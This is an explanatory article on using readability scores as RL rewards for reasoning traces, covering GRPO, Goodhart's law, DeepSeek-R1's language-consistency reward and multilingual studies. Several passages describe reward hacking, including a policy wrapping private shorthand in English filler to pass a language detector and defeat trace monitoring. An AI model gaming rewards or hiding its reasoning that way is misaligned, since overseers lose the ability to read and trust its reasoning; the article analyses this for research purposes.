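# What happens when readability scores for AI reasoning are used as training rewards

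## Reasoning traces, readability scores and Goodhart's law

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes while it works on a problem, before it gives its final answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought. A trace usually contains attempts, checks and changes of plan that the final answer leaves out, and its length varies a great deal from model to model. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared twelve open models and found that Google's Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens per trace, while Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes.)

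People read traces because the text carries part of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps to produce one token, so any longer chain of steps has to pass through the written text. A second model can therefore read the trace and flag signs of intended misbehaviour, and developers can use the trace to notice broken tests or memorised answers. The paper concedes that although the information must be somewhere in the trace, a person may not be able to decode it.

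Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that gives reasoning models much of their skill, can make traces harder to read. Some developers have responded by rewarding readable text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, rewarded its R1 model during training for keeping the trace in one language. Every reward of this kind depends on an automatic score, and a score that measures readability well in existing text may measure it badly after a model has trained for thousands of steps to raise it.

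### Training that scores only the answer

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and then learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the text that scored well. The model being trained is called the policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) explains how the general theory applies to text. The situation at each step is the prompt plus everything the policy has written so far, and the action is choosing the next token. The reward is normally zero until the text ends, when the whole output receives a single number.

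For mathematics, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one. For code, it can run tests. Outcome-based reinforcement learning uses only such checkable results and does not score the reasoning trace. A trace in plain English and one in clipped shorthand that switches between English and Chinese both earn a reward of 1 if they lead to the same correct answer. Korbak and his co-authors compare the trace in this setting to a model's activations, the internal numbers that pass between its layers, because training shapes the trace only through its contribution to a correct answer.

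Reasoning traces are readable mostly because the model learned from human text before reinforcement learning began, and it still reasons in roughly the way people write. The outcome reward has no term that preserves this. Korbak and his co-authors cite earlier experiments in which models drifted away from legible English under outcome-based rewards, and they suggest that the drift could grow as developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning.

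Drift into private code is only a possibility, and some measurements point the other way. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked the perplexity of a policy's solutions during outcome-based training, meaning how surprising the text was to the original model before that training. Perplexity fell, so the policy was converging on solutions that the original model already found likely, which is hard to reconcile with such drift. Because the reward leaves the wording free, whether drift occurs depends on the starting model, the tasks and the length of training.

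The idea of scoring the trace itself predates readability rewards. In process supervision, a reward model grades each step of the reasoning, usually for correctness. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find that step-by-step graders often help when a system has to choose among finished solutions, but that their advantage is much less clear when their scores are used as training rewards. Training on these scores can lead to severe reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noisier scores, perhaps because so few steps have good labels. Readability is at least as hard to label as correctness, so readability rewards may have the same problem.

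### How GRPO turns scores into training

Most of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second large model to estimate the policy's expected reward, and an output counts as good only if its reward exceeds that estimate. GRPO drops the second model and compares outputs with one another.

The procedure starts with one question, for which the policy writes a group of outputs (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). Each output receives a reward r. GRPO then computes an advantage for every output i in the group:

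A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in output i receives the same advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the outcome-based reward r as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

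If five of eight outputs are correct, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each correct output has an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. Every token in a correct output gets the same +0.77, including any digression, stray foreign word or odd abbreviation that didn't contribute to the solution. A habit that appears more often in correct outputs than in wrong ones will therefore become more common. If all eight outputs are correct, every advantage is zero and the question doesn't change the policy, because the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with its peers, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

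Two mechanisms limit how fast the policy changes. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability very far in one update. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, discourages the policy from departing from a reference model. The KL penalty is the one part of the standard recipe that bears on wording, and it favours ordinary prose only because the reference model writes ordinary prose. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference model with the current policy at each round, so the reference model can also drift over a long run.

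### Four families of readability metric

A readability metric is any automatic score meant to measure how easily a person or another model can follow a reasoning trace. The simplest is a language detector, a small classifier that measures how much of a trace is in the desired language. Perplexity and related metrics measure how closely the trace resembles what a reference model would write. A judge model is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's text. Weaker-reader tests check whether a less capable model can use the trace.

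These metrics measure different things, and their scores differ even before training. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduces a judge that grades each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the text, which must be in that person's language. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning that the answer needed. In one example, an English question about the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, a complete derivation in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, while a single line stating that the square root of 25 must be computed scores 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage.

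The judge gave all five models in the study legibility scores above 97% of the maximum for their correct answers on hard problems. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 99.7%. Roytburg and her co-authors tested whether traces from twelve models, including GPT-OSS-120B, helped weaker models solve problems. They cut each trace into steps, gave two small models (Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B) opening portions of every length, let them finish the problem, and averaged their accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve at solving problems but came eleventh at helping the small models solve them. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came first at helping the small models but eleventh on a measure of redundancy, because its traces are so repetitive.

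The two studies used mostly different problems, so the comparison is rough, but their results don't contradict each other. A terse trace can be easy to follow sentence by sentence and still skip steps that a weak reader needs, while a rambling one can be tiresome for a person but include steps that help a small model. Across all twelve models, Roytburg and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.39) between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its traces to weaker models. The models had different makers and training recipes, so this correlation cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the pattern. It does mean that "readable" covers several properties, and a reward for one of them does not constrain the others.

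### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, said that a reliable pattern in past data "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it to control events. The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define Goodhart's law more precisely in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal that can't be observed directly and a measurable proxy for it. Here the goal is how easily a reader can follow the trace, and the proxy is the readability metric. They distinguish four variants, and each has a counterpart in readability training.

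Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that raise the score, so the trace that a judge model grades best out of a thousand is probably overrated. Suppose that true readability and the judge's error are normally distributed with the same spread. A trace that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point more readable than average. The loss is unavoidable but mild, since higher-scoring traces are still more readable on average.

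How mild the effect is depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model with different kinds of noise. When the errors are normally distributed, the effect stays weak. When they are usually small but occasionally enormous, with a heavier-tailed distribution than the goal itself, the relationship reverses among the best-scoring cases, and a higher score goes with a worse result. The theorem does not apply exactly to a judge that grades from 0 to 4, because the judge's errors are limited in size. But a judge that is accurate almost everywhere and gives full marks to one odd kind of gibberish is probably still dangerous to train against.

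Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes outputs outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy. Among ordinary traces, low perplexity goes with fluent prose, but a trace that repeats one sentence over and over can have lower perplexity than any good explanation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that typical outputs avoid this failure and that optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. Reinforcement learning moves a model away from its typical outputs, so validating a metric on existing traces is only a limited test of it.

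In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but the correlation breaks when somebody acts on the proxy alone. Careful explanations tend to be long, but a reward that rises with length yields padding, which is text that raises the score but that the solution does not need. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same mechanism for answers in general, in which informative answers are longer, a reward model learns to reward length, and selection then favours longer answers that are no better.

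Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with aims of its own. In readability training, a policy that gets its answers from private shorthand could surround the shorthand with English filler, and a language detector would pass the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside in 2022 because the models in its experiments were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. But deliberate manipulation may not be necessary. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the cobra effect as adversarial Goodhart. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story that the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Like a bounty, GRPO reinforces whatever the policy happened to write when the score was high, so filler that appeared by chance in a few high-scoring outputs will spread without any planning by the policy.

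### Adding readability to the reward

The plainest way to train for readability is to add it to the reward:

R = correctness + λ × readability

Correctness is 1 or 0, readability is a score between 0 and 1, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the developer chooses. As a hypothetical example, suppose a policy can write in two styles. Style A is terse, gets 62% of problems right and has a readability score of 0.4. Style B spells everything out, gets 55% right and scores 1.0. The average reward is 0.62 + 0.4λ for style A and 0.55 + λ for style B. Style B has the higher reward when 0.6λ exceeds 0.07, or when λ is above about 0.117. Above that weight, the reward favors a style that is seven percentage points less accurate, a loss that researchers call a legibility tax.

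A common refinement is a gated reward, which adds the bonus only when another condition holds, usually a correct answer. With a gated bonus of 0.5 × readability, style A averages 0.62 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.744 and style B averages 0.55 × (1 + 0.5 × 1.0) = 0.825, so style B still gets a higher reward.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Readability score | 0.4 | 1.0 |
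| Average reward, added bonus, λ = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Average reward, added bonus, λ = 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Average reward, gated bonus, weight 0.5 | 0.744 | 0.825 |

Gating, which gives no readability bonus to wrong answers, weakens the incentive to trade accuracy for readability but does not remove it. The weight at which style B overtakes style A rises from about 0.117 to about 0.232. At a weight of 0.5, the added bonus would favour style B even if its accuracy fell to 33%, whereas the gated bonus stops favouring it a little below 50%. But a style that is right slightly less often can still earn more total reward if the reward for each right answer is large enough.

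GRPO adds a complication that the averages don't show. A small λ limits the readability bonus only on questions where some outputs are right and others wrong. If the policy always answers a question correctly, correctness is the same for the whole group and drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Only λ × readability is left, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so a weight of 0.01 produces practically the same advantages as a weight of 1. The same holds for an added bonus on questions that the policy always gets wrong, while a gated bonus gives no signal there. On easy questions, the policy therefore trains on readability alone, and the style it learns there can carry over to hard ones. For this reason, the threshold of 0.117 indicates the direction of the pressure but poorly predicts where a real run would tip.

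So far the example has assumed that a score of 1.0 means a readable trace. But a style C could reason as tersely as style A, get the same 62% right, and still score 1.0 by wrapping the result in whatever text the metric rewards. Style C would average 0.62 + λ with the added bonus and 0.93 with the gated one. At any positive weight, it would get a higher average reward than either of the other styles, although it would be no easier to read than style A.

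Readability rewards therefore raise two questions: whether readable reasoning reduces performance, and whether the score still measures readability after training. Researchers can answer the first by training the same model with and without the reward and comparing accuracy on new problems. Accuracy cannot answer the second, because a run with no loss of accuracy could reflect either a real improvement in readability or style C. Telling them apart requires a held-out diagnostic, a measurement that is never used in the reward or to choose training settings. This is partly why Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their own judge.

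## DeepSeek-R1's reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is a ratio of word counts, about as simple as a readability metric can be. The company introduced it to fix a fault in an earlier model, R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes both the fault and the fix.

### How R1-Zero came to mix languages

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. The team skipped the usual training on example answers because it thought human solutions might limit what the model could discover, and trained it directly with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to the correct format, which required the model to put its reasoning between two markers, but it did not score the wording.

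Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its traces were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. The team attributes the mixing to the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. GRPO's KL penalty probably did little to prevent it, because DeepSeek gave the penalty a small coefficient (0.001) and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

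### What DeepSeek changed for R1

The team's motive was mainly commercial, since users prefer reasoning that reads like a person thinking aloud in their own language. Guo and colleagues concede that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential beyond what human habits of reasoning allow, but they still made the reasoning more readable, and the language reward was one of the methods they used.

The team first had R1-Zero write several solutions to each of several thousand problems, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, then rewrote these under an instruction to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. The team fine-tuned V3-Base on this "cold start" data and put the resulting model through a first stage of reinforcement learning, which included the language-consistency reward. They then sampled several solutions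 per problem from the model this produced and kept the correct ones that had no mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. They fine-tuned V3-Base again on these roughly 600,000 solutions and about 200,000 other examples. A second stage of reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps long, applied the language reward again and produced R1.

The second round of fine-tuning started again from V3-Base, so the first-stage reward affected R1 only through the sampled solutions, which the team had also filtered to remove language mixing. The reward acted directly on the released model only in the second stage.

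The paper's scores for each stage show why nobody can read the cost of the reward off the finished model:

| | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL stage | After second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese olympiad (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
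| Codeforces, competitive coding (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese mathematics olympiad and on graduate-level science questions, but much higher on coding. The large drop in mathematics came at the cold-start stage, before any language reward, and the team blames the small size of the cold-start dataset. Too many things changed between the models to attribute the differences in their scores to any one term in the reward.

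### How the reward works

For each trace, DeepSeek computes

language reward = (number of words in the target language) / (number of words in the trace)

and adds the result directly to the rest of the reward. The target is presumably the language of the question, as it was in the cold-start data. The formula leaves open how to count words in Chinese, which has no spaces between them, and whether variable names in code count as English. Filler in the target language would raise the score too.

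In the notation R = correctness + λ × readability, DeepSeek's λ is 1, because the paper's equation has no coefficient on the language term. The model also earns the language reward whether or not its answer is correct. Leaving the format reward aside, a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the target language earns 1, the same as a right answer reasoned entirely in another language.

Real traces mix far less than that, and the effect then depends on the other outputs in the group. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question. If eight are right and eight are wrong, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.5. A trace with 2% foreign words then loses about 0.04 of advantage, while the gap between right and wrong answers is about 2. If all 16 are right and half of them contain 2% foreign words, the clean traces get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Most of the pressure against light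 mixing therefore comes from questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

All of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning questions were in Chinese or English, so the reward never applied to questions in other languages. The team warns that R1 may reason in English when a user writes in one of those languages.

### The ablation on a 7B model

To isolate the reward's effect, the team trained the same model with and without it. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model (R1 has 671 billion) built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fine-tuned on the same cold-start data as R1.

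Language consistency gradually worsened during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, scores on the mathematics benchmark were comparable, and scores on the coding benchmark fell by an amount that the team calls slight but does not quantify in the text.

The first of these results is the most useful because it shows that cleaning the starting data was not enough to prevent language mixing, at least for this model. The model started from traces that DeepSeek had already translated into one language, but outcome-based training brought the mixing back.

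DeepSeek did not report the same comparison for R1 itself, and a small model that has learned from a larger one's solutions may depend on language mixing more or less than the large one does. Two benchmarks are too few to show that the reward hurts coding in particular. The coding loss might also come from something other than reduced language mixing. If the word counter treats variable names as English, the reward discourages writing code in the trace on Chinese questions, which could hurt coding for a reason unrelated to the language the model reasons in. That is a guess, but the ablation can't rule it out.

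The bigger gap is in the evidence for readability. The team concludes that the reward makes the output more readable, but they tracked language consistency, which is also what they rewarded. They report no held-out measure of readability, such as readers' ratings of the traces from the two runs.

### A reward that rose while coding got worse

Elsewhere in the paper, a score outside the reward did reveal a problem. Guo and colleagues plot the helpfulness reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces problems falls. Their explanation does not involve the language reward.

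The helpfulness reward came from a model that DeepSeek trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, with DeepSeek-V3 choosing the better answer in each pair. It scored only the final summary that R1 shows to users, because the team wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The reasoning still got worse, judging by a coding score. The team calls this reward hacking. They limited the problem by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, and they did not use learned reward models for mathematics or coding questions.

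A word count is probably safer than a reward model over a long training run because it has no learned errors that a policy could exploit. But DeepSeek caught the problem with its helpfulness reward only because it also tracked Codeforces performance, which was not part of that reward. A similar check on the language reward would need a measure of language mixing other than the share of words in the target language.

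In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave several models the Chinese version of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and counted language switches after removing formulas and mathematical terms.

| Chinese prompts | R1-Zero (no language reward) | R1 (language reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one switch | 10.9% | 27.1% |
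| Average switches per problem | 0.21 | 4.39 |
| Tokens not in the prompt's language | 0.82% | 0.38% |

R1 kept a larger share of its tokens in one language than R1-Zero did, a measure close to what DeepSeek rewarded, but it switched languages much more often. R1-Zero seldom left Chinese but stayed out of it longer when it did, whereas R1 repeatedly inserted short bits of English. A reward for the share of words in one language would produce this pattern, since twenty scattered English words lower the reward as much as one twenty-word English passage.

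The comparison is suggestive at best, because R1 differs from R1-Zero in its starting data and training questions as well as its reward. Li and colleagues also note that they always took the model's most likely next token, while DeepSeek samples with some randomness, which may be why R1-Zero mixed languages less in their tests than DeepSeek's account would suggest.

### Why a model might reason better in two languages

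The small coding loss in DeepSeek's ablation raised the possibility that mixing languages helps the model. Li and colleagues found plausible mechanisms in the traces of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba that switched languages on 77.4% of the Chinese problems and 0.6% of the English ones. The model often used a single English word in the middle of a Chinese sentence. For example, "undefined", for a division by zero, takes one token, while each of the two Chinese equivalents takes two and is more ambiguous. The model also preferred English for technical terms. Sometimes it switched languages completely when it was stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

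GRPO would reinforce any such habit that tends to accompany correct answers. Li and colleagues looked for this in checkpoints saved during a small model's GRPO training. The share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. At step 600, mixed responses scored 0.662 on average and monolingual ones 0.407. Li and colleagues describe the advantage of mixing as consistent, but at step 1,200 monolingual responses scored higher, at 0.611 compared with 0.555. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each is probably based on a few dozen responses.

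In their main experiment, Li and colleagues used constrained decoding, in which the program that runs the model blocks every token from the unwanted language without changing the model's weights. When they restricted QwQ-32B-Preview to Chinese on the Chinese MATH500 problems, its accuracy fell 5.6 percentage points from about 90.6%. That is a net loss of 28 problems out of 500, and a paired test gave p = 0.0017, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

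On Gaokao Cloze, 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the Chinese-only model instead beat the unconstrained one. The authors attribute this to the unconstrained model drifting into English out of habit, even though it had seen such questions mostly in Chinese and handled them better in Chinese.

They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activations whether a switch at a given point would help. To label the training data, they generated each solution with and without the switch. A switch was helpful if only the version with it reached the right answer, and harmful if only the version without it did. Among 2,144 labelled switches in the MATH500 test data, 1,699 made no difference, 241 helped and 204 hurt. Using the probe to block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points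 on Gaokao Cloze, averaged over five random splits of the data. Each Gaokao test split held only about 24 problems, so the gain on that benchmark is less than one extra problem per split.

Given the count of helpful and harmful switches, the 5.6-point loss is surprisingly large. If switches help about as often as they hurt, banning them should barely change accuracy. Part of the loss may come from the ban itself, which forces the model to continue with a token it considered unlikely, perhaps in the middle of an English phrase. Li and colleagues list this among their limitations. DeepSeek's setup differs because a model trained under a language reward has thousands of steps to learn how to say the same thing in Chinese, while constrained decoding gives it no chance to adapt. The 5.6 points are better read as a rough sign that mixing can matter than as an estimate of how much a language reward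 would lower accuracy.

### Switching often and switching well

Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, studied a much wider range of material, about 7,000 traces from 15 models answering questions in 18 languages. They estimated how features of language switching relate to correct answers, controlling for the model, question difficulty and how well resourced the language is. Density, the probability that the next token is in a different language from the last one, had no significant effect. On this evidence, how often a model switches languages is a poor predictor of whether it will answer correctly.

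The quality of the switches did matter. Lin and Jurgens had a judge model rate code-switching accuracy (whether the switched words carry the right meaning) and code-switching fluency (whether the mixture reads naturally). Answers were more often correct when the switching was more accurate, but less often correct when it was more fluent. In answers to Burmese questions, for example, the mixture read smoothly but used the wrong terms. The fluency result is somewhat uncertain because the judge's fluency ratings correlated only moderately (0.45) with an existing set of human-evaluated scores.

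A later analysis in the same paper covers 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned variants of them. Again, accurate switching was associated with correct answers, and fluent switching was weakly associated with wrong ones. Dense switching now had a small but significant negative association with correctness. These are correlations, and a model may switch more because it is struggling.

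DeepSeek's reward is based on a share of words, so it cannot capture the distinction that mattered in both analyses. A Chinese trace loses the same amount of reward for correctly borrowing the English name of a theorem as for inserting a wrong English term of the same length. The later analysis also suggests a problem with any reward that ties reasoning to the language of the question. In its strongest association, responses that reasoned mainly in English had about 1.5 times the odds of being correct, compared with responses that reasoned mainly in the prompt's language. Only training runs in many languages can settle whether that gap is causal, but if it is, a language-consistency reward would reduce accuracy much more for Swahili speakers than it did for DeepSeek's Chinese and English users.

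## The accuracy cost of rewarding a chosen reasoning language

DeepSeek tested its language reward only on Chinese and English questions, the two languages its model knew best. Other researchers have estimated how much accuracy models lose in many more languages. Their estimates range from about one percentage point to an almost total loss of ability, and much of this variation comes from how each team made the model change language.

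### Forcing the language with a prompt

*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models: four from the R1-Distill series, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and two from the Skywork-OR1 series. The questions came from AIME, a high-school math competition; GPQA, a graduate-level science test; and MGSM, a set of grade-school math word problems. Each question existed in 11 languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

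Asking the model to reason in a particular language often did not work. When the prompt told R1-Distill-32B to think in French about a French AIME question, it reasoned in English 96.7% of the time. The team therefore began the trace with a sentence in the requested language, such as the French for "By request, I will start thinking in French." Because a language model continues the text it is given, it mostly stayed in that language. The table gives averages over the 11 languages, before and after the team added the sentence.

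| Model | AIME traces in the requested language (%) | AIME accuracy (%) | GPQA accuracy (%) | MGSM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 49.0 → 86.6 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 10.5 → 6.9 | 28.6 → 21.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 48.5 → 90.7 | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 40.9 → 95.9 | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
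| Skywork-OR1-7B | 27.6 → 84.1 | 31.2 → 17.2 | 26.6 → 23.4 | 57.3 → 51.7 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

The largest loss was 15.2 points, for Skywork-OR1-32B on AIME. Losses on the easy word problems were much smaller, and R1-Distill-32B even gained slightly.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned R1-Distill-7B on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu, translated by GPT-4o-mini. The largest accuracy drops in the study came from training on Telugu. With 100 examples, the share of AIME traces in Telugu rose from 15.8% to 99.6%, and accuracy fell from 24.3% to 0.2%. On GPQA, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.0% with 100 examples and to 1.6% with 250. GPQA is a four-option multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score about 25%, so the fine-tuned model probably failed to reach a usable answer in most cases.

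The loss of accuracy in Telugu seems to come from the fine-tuning itself rather than from reasoning in Telugu. Before fine-tuning, the model already wrote 94.6% of its MGSM traces in Telugu when asked to, and it got 31.7% of the problems right. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, it wrote 99.6% in Telugu and got only 5.5% right, though the language had hardly changed. Fine-tuning did much less harm in Thai. With 250 examples, 98.3% of MGSM traces were in Thai and accuracy was 45.5%, compared with 47.9% before.

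### Rewarding the language for 500 steps

Qi and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might ease the conflict between language and accuracy. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, tested this on a large scale at Apple and the Hasso Plattner Institute. Their nine models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters: three Qwen3-Base models, which had only learned to predict text; three Qwen3 models with further training; SmolLM3-3B; and two Gemma 3 models. The training questions were puzzles and mathematics problems that a program can generate in many languages and levels of difficulty.

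Each model had a separate training run for each of the same 11 languages, plus multilingual runs that mixed them all. A run lasted 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight outputs per question. The policy therefore produced 256,000 outputs per run, compared with 250 translated solutions.

A correct answer earned a reward of 1, plus 0.5 for following the required format and 0.5 for reasoning in the chosen language. A wrong answer earned nothing, even if it met both of those requirements. A correct, well-formatted answer therefore earned 2 if the model reasoned in the chosen language and 1.5 if it didn't. Dobler and colleagues chose this design after preliminary runs in low-resource languages (those with little text to learn from) had collapsed or overfitted to the format reward. They don't describe those runs in detail, but the overfitting could happen if a model almost never solves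 a Telugu problem and the format bonus doesn't depend on the answer, because neat formatting is then the only thing that reliably earns a reward.

They also left out standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division lets a small bonus dominate training on easy questions. Suppose all eight outputs are correct and well formatted, but two are in the wrong language. Those two get a reward of 1.5 and the others get 2, so the advantages are −0.375 and +0.125. With the division, they would be −1.73 and +0.58.

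### How well the reward controlled the language

A native-reasoning reward gave the language bonus for reasoning in the language of the question, and an English-reasoning reward gave it for reasoning in English. Both worked on languages that appeared in training. After training in one language, models with the native reward reasoned in it 94.9% of the time, and models with the English reward reasoned in English 90.7% of the time. The study describes only one language detector, so these results apparently use the same score as the reward, as in DeepSeek's ablation. The percentages don't show whether a Telugu speaker could follow a Telugu trace.

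Control over the reasoning language was weaker for languages outside the training run. When models trained on one language with the native reward got a question in another, they reasoned in their training language 51.0% of the time, in the language of the question 35.0% of the time, and in English 9.0% of the time. Models trained on multiple languages matched the language of the question even when they had not trained on it.

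GRPO can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally, so Dobler and colleagues used the native reward only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial traces were in the target language. Most of the further-trained Qwen3 models and SmolLM3 met this threshold only for Chinese. The comparison between the two rewards therefore covers five of the nine models and leaves out those with the strongest tendency to reason in English.

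### The gap between English and native reasoning

Among those five models, English reasoning was more accurate by 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points on languages seen in training, with a mean of 2.8. On unseen languages the mean was 4.0, though part of that gap reflects native-reward models reasoning in a third language. These averages exclude eight model-language pairs in which one of the rewards failed to change the reasoning language. Including them lowers the means to 2.4 and 3.4 points, as expected when both versions of a model reason in the same language.

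The gap was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. The figures below show how the gap arises for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They are gains in accuracy over the untrained model on the kinds of task used in training, averaged over 14 evaluation languages.

| Language of training | Gain with native reasoning (points) | Gain with English reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
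| Spanish | 33.6 | 35.5 |
| Russian | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| Bengali | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| Telugu | 27.9 | 34.6 |
| Swahili | 26.2 | 29.5 |

Every run made the model much better, but the gain was smaller with native reasoning. A developer who looked only at accuracy before and after training would not notice the difference.

### Regressions outside the training tasks

The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model lost a large part of its accuracy on easy mathematics when trained on Swahili questions with the native reward, and so did the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model when trained on Bengali. Both improved substantially with the English reward. With the native reward, the smaller model had no such loss when trained on Bengali, nor did the larger one when trained on Swahili. Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

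Other regressions happened even when the reward favoured English reasoning, so reasoning in a weak language can't have caused them. Averaged over the 11 training languages, Qwen3-8B gained 0.9 points on easy mathematics in the language it had trained on, but lost 14.1 points on hard mathematics in that language and 18.1 points in languages it had not trained on. The Qwen3 models that trained on Swahili or Telugu also became far worse at unseen tasks with English content, but kept their ability on those tasks in the training language. Training on English questions mostly prevented the losses in hard mathematics, which points to the language of the questions as the cause. Dobler and colleagues note that they used no KL penalty, and that one might have limited the damage but also made the gains smaller.

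### The missing run without a language reward

Every run in *GRPO Beyond English* used one of two kinds of language reward, so the gap of 1.3 to 4.1 points is the difference between those two rewards. Adding a language reward to training that has none could reduce accuracy by more or less than this, depending on which language the model would have reasoned in without the reward.

*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on this cost. Its method, polyGRPO, has the model write five outputs for each question, one in whatever language it prefers and four in languages specified in the prompt, which are chosen at random from a list of ten. The reward covers correctness and format, but not whether the model follows the language instruction.

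The policy, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mostly used the requested language at first, but gradually stopped, and by the fifth pass through the data it reasoned mainly in English. It switched faster when it was free to choose its language. Before training, it answered Thai questions in Chinese 59% of the time and in Thai 41% of the time. From the third pass onward, it used English more than 99% of the time. Outcome-based reinforcement learning can evidently make a model switch to English without being told to.

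For a model like this one, the English reward is a fair stand-in for no language reward, so the gap that Dobler and colleagues measured is a reasonable estimate of how much accuracy the model loses by reasoning in the native language. This isn't true of some other models, such as Qwen3-4B-Base, which kept reasoning in the language of the question for several languages even when the reward favoured English. If such a model would have stayed in that language anyway, a native-language reward doesn't lower its accuracy, and the gap measures how much accuracy it would gain by switching to English.

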